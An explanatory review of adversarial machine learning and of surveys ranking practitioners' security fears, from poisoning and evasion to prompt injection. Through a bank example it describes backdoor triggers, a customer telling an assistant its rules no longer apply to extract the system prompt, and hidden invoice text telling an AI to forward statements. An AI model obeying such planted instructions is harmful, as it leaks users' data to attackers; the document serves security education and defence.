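# What practitioners fear and what attack papers study in machine-learning security

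## Attacks on machine learning and how threats are described

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A developer gives training data to a learning algorithm, which produces a model, a program that generalises from those examples to new inputs. Banks use such models to spot fraud, and email providers use them to filter spam. Many companies now also build products on large language models, which produce text in reply to text. Because a model's behaviour depends on its data, anyone who can influence that data, or choose the inputs carefully, may be able to make the software misbehave without breaking into it.

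The study of attacks on machine-learning systems is called adversarial machine learning. The field is large and about two decades old. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, counted more than 11,000 works posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Practitioners are the engineers, data scientists, security staff, managers and others who build, run or secure machine-learning systems inside organisations. They are mostly a different group from the researchers who write these papers.

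### A bank with two models

Suppose a bank runs two products built on machine learning. Its fraud classifier takes the details of each card payment (amount, merchant, place, hour) and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the bank blocks payments that score high. Its customer-service assistant runs on a language model rented from an outside developer. The bank gives the assistant written instructions, called the system prompt, and allows it to look up accounts, send emails and read documents that customers upload. For both products, someone collects data, trains a model and deploys it, and then the public uses it.

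Poisoning is tampering with training data to harm the resulting model. Suppose a bank trains a model to detect fraud using old payments, which it labels as fraudulent or honest largely by whether the customer complained. A gang that opens a few hundred accounts can make odd-looking payments to itself and never complain, and those payments then enter the training data as honest ones. Even a small share of malicious records can do harm. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Malicious records at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

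A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The gang gives its odd payments a marker, such as an amount ending in 37 cents at one type of merchant. The classifier learns to treat payments with the marker as honest but handles other payments as well as before, so the bank's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. Months later, the gang spends from stolen cards using the same marker. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the data therefore needs access both during training and during use. A model's developer can also plant one directly, which matters for the assistant because the bank did not train its language model. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that survived later training by the customer.

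At deployment, the bank's engineers set permissions, connect the assistant to the customer database and choose whether merchants see the fraud score or only a yes or no. Insider access matters most here, though an insider can do damage at any stage. A clerk who labels payments can flip the labels. A database administrator can copy the customer table or the model file without knowing any machine learning. Insider access is also a matter of degree. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) separates access within a company, which it takes to include clients as well as employees, from access open to third parties. The bank also faces failures common to any software company, such as stolen passwords and unpatched libraries, which the NIST taxonomy leaves to conventional cybersecurity.

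Most attacks in the research literature happen once the model is in use. The best known is evasion, changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. For example, a thief with a stolen card might split one large purchase into four small ones, or buy at noon instead of 3 a.m., to keep the fraud score below the bank's threshold. Researchers call an input altered in this way, usually only slightly, an adversarial example. In their papers, the attacker often finds the alteration with a gradient-based attack, which uses the model's derivatives to compute which change will raise its error most.

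Two further attacks extract information from the fraud classifier. In model stealing, a dishonest merchant who can see the scores submits a long series of payments, records the score for each and trains a copy of the classifier on the results. The merchant can then practise evasion on the copy, where failed attempts have no consequences. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that researchers recovered a credit-risk model from the online service BigML with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a given person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on, so in one simple version the attacker measures the model's error on the record and concludes that it was in the training data if the error is below the average for training records. This would usually reveal little of interest about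 a customer, but if the bank had trained the classifier only on people who had once fallen for a scam, it would reveal that the person was one of them.

The bank's assistant is also open to another family of attacks. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets text typed into a web form run as a database command. In prompt injection, the attacker exploits this weakness by supplying text that makes the application follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, for example a customer who types that the bank's earlier rules no longer apply and asks for the system prompt. A jailbreak looks similar, but the user gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a convincing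 phishing email, whether or not the bank's own instructions mention the subject. The terms overlap in practice, and the NIST taxonomy classifies jailbreaks as one type of direct prompting attack.

Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the victim is often the user. For example, a fraudster might send a customer an invoice with a line of pale text telling any AI system to forward the customer's recent statements to a certain address. The customer then uploads the invoice and asks an assistant what it is for. Such attacks are hard to police because the wording need not be suspicious. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but only content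 to report if the user asked for a summary. The sender also matters, because an assistant that distrusts outside email but trusts colleagues is vulnerable to a malicious colleague.

Data leakage means confidential data reaching someone who should not have it, whatever the cause. Unlike most of the other terms in this list, it names an outcome rather than a method. Membership inference leaks a little data, while the booby-trapped invoice or an employee who attaches the wrong spreadsheet may leak a lot. A bank manager who worries about "data leakage" could mean any of these.

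Few of these attacks require a break-in. Siva Kumar and colleagues classified each attack on their list by whether the attacker violates the usual technical rules of access. They found no violation in evasion, poisoning, model stealing or membership inference, because the attacker sends the system the same kind of traffic as everyone else. They did find one when a supplier plants a backdoor, when someone tampers with a model as the customer downloads it, and when an attacker exploits bugs in the surrounding software.

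### Threat models

Whether someone could evade a fraud classifier depends on who the attacker is, which a threat model describes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual four parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Some papers leave out strategy. For a gang with a batch of stolen card numbers, a threat model might read as follows.

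- **Goal:** to get as much money as possible through before the bank cancels the cards.
- **Knowledge:** the bank scores payments somehow, and large foreign purchases tend to fail. The gang does not know which details the classifier uses, what data the bank trained it on or where the threshold lies.
- **Capabilities:** the gang chooses the amount, merchant and time. It gets a handful of attempts per card and sees only "approved" or "declined".
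- **Strategy:** try small purchases first, keep to amounts that worked before, and switch merchants after a refusal.

Changing one line of the threat description changes the problem. If a bank employee sells the gang a copy of the model, the knowledge line now includes the model's internals, and the gang can work out its payments offline and get them right the first time. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the model's internals, and black-box when the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, where the attacker might know the type of model but not its parameters. Papers draw these boundaries in different places. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the white-box assumption is strong, but explain that it is used to test a system or defence against the worst case.

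Security specialists sort attackers' goals by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that the system's outputs remain what its owner intends, and availability means that legitimate users can use the system. The table applies these categories to the bank, drawing on Grosse and colleagues for attacks on classifiers and on Vassilev and colleagues for attacks on language models.

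| Attack | Stage | What the attacker must be able to do | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Data collection or training | Add or change training records or their labels | Availability, or integrity if aimed at chosen cases |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Plant a trigger, then include it in later inputs | Integrity |
| Evasion | Use | Alter the input | Integrity |
| Model stealing | Use | Send many inputs and see the outputs | Confidentiality of the model |
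| Membership inference | Use | Submit a record and see the output | Confidentiality of the training data |
| Direct prompt injection | Use | Write to the assistant | Integrity or confidentiality |
| Jailbreak | Use | Write to the assistant | The developer's limits on misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Use | Place text where the assistant will read it | Any of the three |

### Models, systems and accidents

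In a real bank, the fraud classifier would work alongside other checks. Before a payment reaches it, one fixed rule rejects cards that customers have reported lost, and another caps the number of payments per hour. The bank then compares the classifier's output with a threshold, sends a text message asking the customer to confirm, and then has a human review the doubtful cases. The ML model is only the trained predictor, while the ML system is the whole product, including its filters, accounts, rules and people.

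Attack papers typically study deep-learning models, but these are only part of Facebook's defence against spam. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers. The first looks for signs of automated activity, the second checks whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and the third looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. Only the fourth, which uses deep-learning models, examines the content itself. A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually cannot tell which one blocked the attempt.

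An attacker may be able to beat a system without fooling its model, and fooling the model may not be enough. A fraudster who persuades a customer by phone to confirm a payment has beaten the bank, even if the classifier scored the payment correctly. An injected instruction telling the bank's assistant to forward bank statements fails if the bank hasn't given the assistant the ability to send email.

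Threats can also be distinguished by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "security" for deliberate attacks and "safety" for unintended harm, though it notes that many people use "AI safety" more broadly, to include malicious use. Suppose the bank's fraud classifier misses twice as much fraud in March as in February. This is a security problem if a gang has learned to evade the classifier, but a safety problem if a new payment app has become popular and honest spending no longer looks like the training data. The paper gives the analogy of a message sent down a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but someone who alters the message on purpose can recompute it, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, fresh training data may well fix the problem caused by the app, but it may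 work against the gang for only a week.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) found that survey respondents often confuse attacks on machine learning with accidental faults, which can produce identical symptoms. One respondent described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which an over-represented family of malware had warped a detection model, but the cause was a badly configured filter. Practitioners can also confuse attacks on machine learning with ordinary security threats. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports that a participant might start a sentence talking about evasion and end it talking about cryptographic keys.

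A threat ranking orders threats by how much they concern practitioners, who place data leakage, poisoned data, prompt injection and ordinary security failures near the top. Research emphasis is the share of published work on each kind of attack or defence. Papers have concentrated on gradient-based evasion of image classifiers and, more recently, on jailbreaks. Apruzzese and colleagues saw this difference as a real gap between research and practice. Practitioners may be overlooking attacks that will one day do them serious harm, researchers may be studying attackers who do not exist, or both. It is also possible that neither group is wrong and the comparison is misleading, because a security manager ranks threats by what could hurt one company soon, whereas a researcher looks for a problem that nobody has solved.

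## What practitioners feared before language models spread

The first threat ranking for machine learning came from Microsoft, where Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each organisation they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked respondents to pick the single attack that would affect their organisation most.

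| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing private training data by querying the model) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 2 |
| Reprogramming (making a model do another job, such as counting squares with an image classifier) | 0 |
| Physical adversarial examples (altering a real object, such as glasses that fool face recognition) | 0 |
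| Malicious provider (running a machine-learning service and recovering customers' training data) | 0 |
| Supply chain (tampering with a model during download) | 0 |
| Exploiting software dependencies | 0 |

Evasion, the attack that researchers study most, got two votes, even though it was prominent in the interviews. The list of attacks came from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, the 2019 catalogue by Siva Kumar and others, which puts evasion first.

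The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, which the paper does not explain. Its table of industries also adds up to 29, so the team may have counted one organisation twice. It is also unclear whose choice counted when a developer and a security officer disagreed. Poisoning leads by enough that these problems would not change its rank, but membership inference and evasion are only one vote apart.

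The Microsoft team counted 22 of the 28 organisations as working in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government, and ten were cybersecurity companies. The sample had no startups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. Other organisations could easily have voted differently. A group of carmakers, for instance, might have put physical adversarial examples first. Respondents in this sample were interested in them, but nobody voted for them, and the team suggests this is because the organisations did not have products like cars or drones.

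The team links the fear of poisoning to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations with users, some of whom sent it abusive messages. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) recount in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that it was posting harmful tweets within 24 hours and that Microsoft suspended it. One financial-technology company, which used machine learning to suggest products to customers, told the interviewers it was "worried about inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". The fear is reasonable for a company whose system learns from its users. But the interviews may have brought Tay to mind, since the interviewers worked for Microsoft and the 2019 catalogue gives Tay as one of two examples of poisoning.

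The ranking also depends on how finely the list divides the threats. Three of the attacks (model inversion, membership inference and the malicious provider) expose private training data, and together they got seven votes. Adding model stealing brings the total for breaches of confidentiality to 13, which is more than poisoning got. But poisoning and backdoors both corrupt a model before anyone uses it, and together they got 14 votes. The Microsoft team wrote that organisations "care most about attacks that can lead to potential breach of privacy", even though poisoning came first in the table.

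Even in these interviews, attacks on machine learning were not the main worry. All 28 organisations called the security of their AI systems important, but they still emphasised traditional security, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called adversarial machine learning futuristic and said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box". Spearphishing, which is deceptive email aimed at a particular person, was not on the list, so the analyst could not have voted for it. The option closest to conventional security, exploiting software dependencies, got no votes, perhaps because respondents thought the question was about attacks specific to machine learning.

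### Asking before naming any attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues began a later survey with an open question. They circulated the paper in 2022 as *Why do so?* and published it in a journal in 2023 as *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 people, about two-thirds of them machine-learning engineers, machine-learning researchers or data scientists. Only about a third reported knowledge of security, and about 35 were academics with no industry experience. The team recruited through personal contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, so the sample may lean towards people already interested in the subject.

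The questionnaire opened with a question about "the most pressing security challenges" in the respondent's daily work and the organisation's AI workflows, products or systems, before any mention of a specific attack. Two researchers then labelled each answer by theme, giving it several labels, or codes, if it raised several concerns. The table shows how many codes they agreed on.

| Theme | Codes | Examples |
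|---|---|---|
| Data | 52 | "Data leak", health records, sharing data safely |
| Conventional security | 35 | Access control, vulnerable open-source software |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 | Poisoning (7), evasion (3), model stealing (1), general worries about such attacks |
| Organisational problems | 20 | Convincing managers of the risks, protecting intellectual property |
| Privacy | 16 | Data protection, complying with the law |
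| General machine-learning problems | 10 | Explaining a model's outputs, data that changes over time |

Attacks on machine learning account for about one in seven codes. The survey asked about the security of AI systems, and a thief with a stolen password can get into an AI system as easily as any other, so answers about conventional security and privacy were on topic. Grosse and colleagues remark that respondents gave such answers even though the survey had "explicitly asked" about attacks on machine learning, but its wording was broader.

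The biggest theme, data, is hard to interpret because more than half of its codes went to answers as vague as "data leak" or "data security". The totals also depend on how the researchers sorted answers into themes. They counted model stealing once, but protecting intellectual property seven times, and filed the latter under organisational problems. In the Microsoft interviews, a retailer's worry that someone might reverse-engineer its proprietary algorithm served as an example of concern about model stealing. Even so, moving all seven codes to attacks on machine learning would bring that total only to 28, still below conventional security.

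Later in the questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of five attacks that did not name them. They rated each attack's relevance to their work on a four-step scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant" and explained why. Grosse and colleagues started with the six attacks that received votes in the Microsoft interviews and merged two of them to avoid confusion. They also added an invented attack, in which tampered training data deletes a model that has not been trained yet. The table lists the attacks in the order respondents saw them.

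| Attack | Named in the open question | Replies on why it was relevant | Replies on why it was not | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 7 | 69 | 51 | 2.37 |
| Evasion | 3 | 54 | 49 | 1.99 |
| Backdoor | None recorded | 43 | 49 | 1.76 |
| Invented attack | – | – | – | 0.26 |
| Membership inference | None recorded | 45 | 45 | 1.71 |
| Model stealing | 1 | 45 | 40 | 1.71 |

The averages include people who gave no rating, so the ranking is more informative than the values. Unfortunately, everyone saw the attacks in the same sequence, and apart from the invented attack, the ratings never rise over that sequence. Grosse and colleagues suspect that poisoning scored highest because people got tired. They also offer the simpler explanation that practitioners do fear poisoning most, and elsewhere in the paper they treat the ratings as confirming the Microsoft result. The differences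 among the other four real attacks are small enough to be chance.

The open question is better evidence on this point because respondents answered it before they saw any descriptions. Poisoning led there too, although seven mentions against three is weak evidence. The invented attack scored far below all the real ones, so the ratings were not just noise.

Evasion came last among the attacks that anyone chose in the 2020 Microsoft vote, but had the second-highest rating in this 2022 survey. Its place near the start of the questionnaire may have raised its rating. The Microsoft format may also have hidden concern about evasion, because when each respondent can choose only one attack, an attack that everyone considers the second-worst gets no votes.

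The ratings also varied by industry. The 15 respondents from IT security companies gave backdoors an average of 3.0, compared with 1.6 among everyone else, and they also rated evasion and membership inference significantly higher. Backdoors and poisoning tied for first place in this group's ratings. Fifteen people is a small group, but the result is a reason to treat the Microsoft vote with caution, because cybersecurity companies made up over a third of its sample.

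### How the question shapes the answer

In the 2022 survey, respondents named poisoning seven times unprompted, but after they had read a description of it, 69 replies gave a reason why it was relevant. For membership inference, the count rose from no recorded mentions to 45. Part of the increase comes from asking about relevance, since a threat can be relevant without being among the most pressing. But reading a description also reminds people of attacks they would not have thought of, or tells them about an attack for the first time.

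Pollsters know this effect well. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election, which asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was on a list of five options, 58% chose it, but only 35% of those asked an open question named it. In the open version, 43% gave an issue that was not on the list, compared with 8% of those who heard the list, who were also free to name something else. Pew generally puts open questions of this kind near the start of a questionnaire, as Grosse and colleagues did, because people tend to repeat ideas from earlier questions.

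Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people from European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant described a project, drew how its data and models fitted together, and talked about possible threats before the interviewers showed them specific attacks. Eleven participants brought up data breaches at some point in the interview, and three brought up membership inference. Although their companies were smaller than most in the Microsoft study, these participants also worried more about data than about the attacks in the literature.

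Practitioners can misunderstand the name of an attack. When one participant saw the word "backdoor", he started talking about malicious Python modules, which are ordinary software. If someone like him had picked "backdoored ML" in the Microsoft vote, his choice would have counted as concern about a machine-learning attack. Grosse and colleagues reduced this risk by describing attacks without naming them, though some of their respondents still confused one attack with another.

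These studies are not fully independent. Most examples in the 2019 catalogue came from research papers, and the Microsoft team took its options from that catalogue. Grosse and colleagues took their five attacks from the Microsoft results, and Bieringer and colleagues used the same results to choose which attacks to show at the end of their interviews. So an attack missing from the original catalogue was unlikely to appear in the later lists. Kakkad and colleagues also cite the Microsoft interviews as an inspiration for their survey of 12 professionals.

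Other writers have also changed the vote's meaning when repeating it. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, mentions the work by Siva Kumar and colleagues and then lists "the three most common attacks reported in practice" as poisoning, model stealing and model inversion. These are the first three rows of the Microsoft table, in the same order. If that is where the list came from, the survey presents attacks that people feared as attacks that had happened to them. The Microsoft team had asked which attack would hurt an organisation most. A bank could sensibly choose poisoning because the damage would be severe, even if it had never seen a case and did not expect one soon.

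Practitioners therefore feared poisoning most only if we count just the attacks that researchers had already named. Among those, poisoning came first in the forced vote, the unprompted answers and the later ratings, and this agreement is some evidence for the ranking even though each measure has problems. But when people could name any security problem, they brought up data and conventional security much more often. A researcher choosing which machine-learning attack to work on might reasonably start from the vote, while the open answers would be more useful to a manager dividing a whole security budget.

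Both rankings come from answers collected before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Over half of the respondents to the 2022 survey used supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the eleven attacks on the Microsoft list included neither prompt injection nor jailbreaks. Later rankings cover applications that read emails, search documents and act on written instructions. Because these are a different kind of system, poisoning could rank lower even if the practitioners of 2020 have not changed their minds.

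## What practitioners fear in language-model applications

By 2025, surveys of practitioners included questions specifically about applications built on language models. Four concerns recur in the answers: data leakage, misuse of the model's outputs, prompt injection and insider access. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to rank all four. Two small academic studies, a list from a security non-profit and three large industry surveys each cover some of them, but they differ on which concern comes first.

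"Misuse of outputs" is the vaguest of the four. It can mean that a clerk trusts a wrong answer from the bank's AI assistant, or that other software runs the assistant's text as a command without checking it. It can also mean that a criminal uses a language model to write phishing emails, which may not involve the bank's assistant at all. Surveys often list attackers' use of AI alongside threats to an organisation's own AI systems.

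### Security staff and developers

Large organisations often have a security operations centre, a team that watches their networks for signs of attack. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in such centres at 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe. All had used language models. Each participant suggested uses for the models, sketched a workflow that included one and argued against the design. The interviewer then asked how likely and how damaging each of five risks would be: hallucination (the model makes something up), bias, drift (the model gets worse as the world changes), over-reliance on the model, and data leakage.

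Participants in almost all the interviews rated over-reliance highest. They feared that an analyst who trusts the model will dismiss an alert about a real intrusion, and a few admitted that they didn't always check the model's answers. These teams' main problem with older detection tools had been false alarms, but one security chief said the problem had shifted to missed attacks.

Participants also thought a data leak would do serious damage, since their centres handle customer logs and sometimes patient records. All but one distrusted the companies that provide the models. Almost all considered leakage easy to prevent by running the model on their own machines, even though 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their centres.

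The researchers deliberately limited the five risks to consequences of using a language model, which excluded attack techniques such as prompt injection. Participants kept bringing up prompt injection and data poisoning anyway. One analyst warned that no reliable defence against injection exists, and an engineer rated the danger high for public applications but lower for private ones. Over-reliance therefore ranked first only against four other risks, none of them an attack technique. It is closer to a safety problem than a security one, though an attacker could exploit it. For example, an intruder might plant a line in a log file to make the model summarise the traffic as routine, and a tired analyst might accept the summary.

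Developers at a small company gave a different answer. Their product uses a rented language model to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and write market reports. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three published methods of finding threats to a diagram of this product. Seven developers read a report on the results and were consistent in naming prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information as the three "most valuable threats", because the product takes in untrusted documents and holds customer data.

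A developer can find a threat valuable to learn about without fearing it most. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that novelty influenced the choices. The developers also had few risks to choose from, because the three methods had identified only four of the ten on a standard industry list. They picked three of those four, leaving out attacks that run up computing costs. None of the methods had identified the risk of giving a model too much freedom to act, so the developers had little reason to name it.

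"Poisoning" has a broader meaning in this study than in the older surveys. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a company that doesn't develop its own models, and they include manipulated data that enters a running workflow. The Microsoft vote of 2020 concerned training data. Under the broader definition, a malicious PDF could count as poisoning, prompt injection or both.

### Data leakage in the large surveys

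Data leakage ranked first by a wide margin in a financial-sector survey that asked respondents to identify the three greatest security risks when using AI. *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports 340 responses, collected between January and March 2026 from individuals rather than institutions. Banks and credit unions supplied 37% of the respondents and financial-technology firms 19%, while the rest included insurers, cloud providers and regulators.

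| Risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Leakage of sensitive data through prompts, files, chat history or other means | 61% |
| Excessive permissions or weak authorisation for AI agents and tools | 33% |
| Unauthorised access through tools that retrieve documents for the model | 27% |
| Disclosure of sensitive data through the model's behaviour | 23% |
| No audit trail or monitoring of what the AI does | 23% |
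| Exposed passwords, keys or other credentials | 19% |
| Prompt injection or jailbreaks | 19% |
| Deepfakes and other AI-assisted deception | 16% |
| Breaking regulations or policies | 16% |
| AI-driven attacks that evade detection | 12% |
| Data poisoning or attacks on training | 10% |
| Risks from AI suppliers | 10% |
| Tampering with the model's connections to tools | 9% |
| Model theft | 3% |

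Poisoning and model stealing ranked first and second in the Microsoft vote but are near the bottom here. Renting models may explain part of the drop, because a bank that rents its language model has no model of its own to steal and may have no training data to poison. The two surveys also covered different industries and offered different options, so comparing them can't show whether any individual practitioner's views changed.

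The leakage and prompt injection options in this table overlap, so the table does not show that three times as many people fear leakage as fear prompt injection. A respondent who worries that an injected instruction will make the bank's assistant reveal account details could choose either option or both, and the wording "or other means" makes the leakage option very broad. The alliance's report describes the main danger as staff accidentally exposing data through ordinary use, and one security chief recalled employees who put customer records into a public language model to reconcile them.

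The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) covers more industries and countries. The Forum surveyed 804 people in 92 countries between August and October 2025. They included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives, and some academics and people from civil society, so not all were practitioners. Asked which cybersecurity issue related to generative AI concerned them most, 34% chose data leaks, 29% chose the "advancement of adversarial capabilities" and 13% chose the technical security of AI systems. Among chief executives, the figures were 30%, 28% and 15%.

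These percentages add up to about 100% across all the options, which implies that each person chose one. They are therefore not comparable with the alliance's 61%, because its respondents could choose three risks.

The second most common choice was adversarial capabilities, for which the Forum's examples are phishing, malware development and deepfakes. Criminals can use these against a company that has never used a language model, so they are not threats to AI systems. Without those answers, data leaks would account for nearly half of the remainder and the technical security of AI systems for less than a fifth. This is a rough calculation, because people who chose adversarial capabilities would have had to choose something else.

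A year earlier, 47% had chosen attackers' capabilities and 22% data leaks, and the Forum called the change a "striking reversal". Respondents may have become more worried about leaks. But each could choose only one option, so the share choosing attackers' capabilities could have fallen from 47% to 29% even if nobody had become less afraid of attackers.

The Forum also asked security chiefs and chief executives which cyber risks concerned them most for their organisations. Chief executives ranked fraud and phishing first and AI vulnerabilities second. Security chiefs ranked ransomware first, followed by supply-chain disruption and software flaws, so AI vulnerabilities were not in their top three. As in the 2020 and 2022 surveys, respondents mostly named conventional security risks when the question was broad enough to include them.

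### How OWASP ranks prompt injection

Prompt injection ranks highest on the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list written specifically for language-model applications. Its publisher, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP (2026), is a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks for developers. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used the 2025 edition as the standard for checking their three methods. The third edition appeared in August 2026.

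| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or freedom than the application needs) | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain (compromised models, data or software from outside) | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (such as attackers running up computing costs) | 10 |
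| 7 | Misinformation (wrong output that people or software act on) | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (the system prompt or other hidden material gets out) | 7, under a narrower name |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the databases that applications search for relevant text) | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling (other software uses the output without proper checks) | 5 |

Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For 2026, the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for software classifiers to sort them by type, according to the project's founder, Steve Wilson, as reported by ReversingLabs (2026). The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident records for one-quarter, according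 to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by Invicti, which sells application-security tools.

The disclosure of sensitive information ranked similarly in the practitioner vote and the incident record. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

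Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation for the shortage of recorded injections: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This could be right. Vulnerability databases also mostly record flaws in published products, so a successful injection against one company's private assistant might never appear there. But the same argument could defend any popular fear with few recorded cases, so if OWASP accepts it, a lack of incidents can't really count as evidence against the fear of prompt injection.

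The weights don't obviously produce the published order, either. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of each risk's positions in the vote and the incident record, prompt injection, which came first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure of sensitive information would have scored 2 if it came second in both, and would have taken first place. So OWASP must have combined something other than positions, such as vote totals in which prompt injection had a large lead, or its editors must have used their own judgement.

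The list is therefore closer to a record of expert judgement than to a survey of fears. Its voters assessed language-model applications in general, while the Forum asked chief executives and security chiefs about their own organisations. The voters had also chosen to contribute to a project on AI security, so they were not a random sample of practitioners. Earlier editions of the list may also influence later votes. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends the list to financial institutions as a starting point for finding threats, and a practitioner who learned from the 2025 edition that prompt injection is the top risk might well vote the same way in 2026.

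### Insiders and their access

Malicious insiders rank low wherever surveys list them as an option. In the World Economic Forum survey, insider threats came sixth of seven cyber risks for chief executives of both highly resilient and insufficiently resilient organisations.

Thales (2026), which sells data-security products, commissioned a larger survey for its annual Data Threat Report. S&P Global 451 Research asked 3,120 people in 20 countries to rank the three that concerned them most from a list of six threat actors. State-backed attackers came first, with 63% placing them in the top three, and two kinds of malicious insider came last.

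But malicious insiders came last partly because Thales split them into two options, one for those who want money and one for those with other motives. Based on the counts in its chart, about 43% of respondents chose one option and about 35% chose the other. Some people will have chosen both, so the share who chose at least one could be anywhere from 43% to 78%. A single option for malicious insiders could have finished ahead of state-backed attackers or still come last. The question also concerned threats to data in general, not to AI systems.

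Careless insiders are harder to count because surveys count their actions as data leakage. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that employees forward work data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. The staff who put customer records into a public language model were also insiders. If worries like these account for a large part of the alliance's 61%, insider access is a major concern that is being recorded as data leakage.

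Practitioners also worry about the access they give to AI. Excessive permissions for agents and tools came second in the financial survey, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third on the OWASP list, the biggest rise apart from that of unbounded consumption. An assistant with broad access can reveal confidential information to ordinary employees. A participant in Thurner's study, whose job was to test the organisation's defences, found that a badly configured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would reveal the salaries of all employees. The subtitle of Thales's report, "AI is the new insider threat", refers to AI agents with access to company data, but the survey did not ask respondents to compare such agents with human insiders.

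The table shows where the four concerns stand in each source. It leaves out the Thales question about AI risks, whose answer options were as broad as "trust" and "hygiene".

| Source | Data leakage | Misuse of outputs | Prompt injection | Insider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurner and colleagues | High impact, but easy to prevent | Over-reliance rated highest of five | Not on the list, but participants raised it | Not on the list |
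| Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues | Among the three most valued findings | Not found by the three methods | Among the three most valued findings | No result reported |
| OWASP | 2nd of 10 | Misinformation 7th, improper output handling 10th | 1st of 10 | No entry for human insiders; excessive agency 3rd |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 1st, 61% | No direct option | Joint 6th, 19% | No direct option; permissions for AI 2nd, 33% |
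| World Economic Forum | 1st, 34% | No direct option | No direct option | 6th of 7 in a separate question to chief executives |

The disagreement may be partly due to differences in who responded. Three-quarters of the alliance's respondents were managers, directors or executives, who have to answer to customers and regulators when data leaks, whatever the cause. OWASP's voters include professionals who attack and defend these applications and think in terms of techniques. The security staff in Thurner's study mostly use language models as tools for their own work, so the failure they are most likely to encounter is a wrong answer. No survey has given all three groups the same list, so this explanation remains a guess.

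### Sponsors and headlines

Companies with something to sell pay for much of this research. Anjuna sponsored the financial survey and sells confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a program processes it. The Cloud Security Alliance lists an Anjuna collaborator among the report's contributors, and the report recommends confidential computing or the hardware behind it in several places. Its central message, that AI risk is "primarily a data problem", also favors Anjuna's business.

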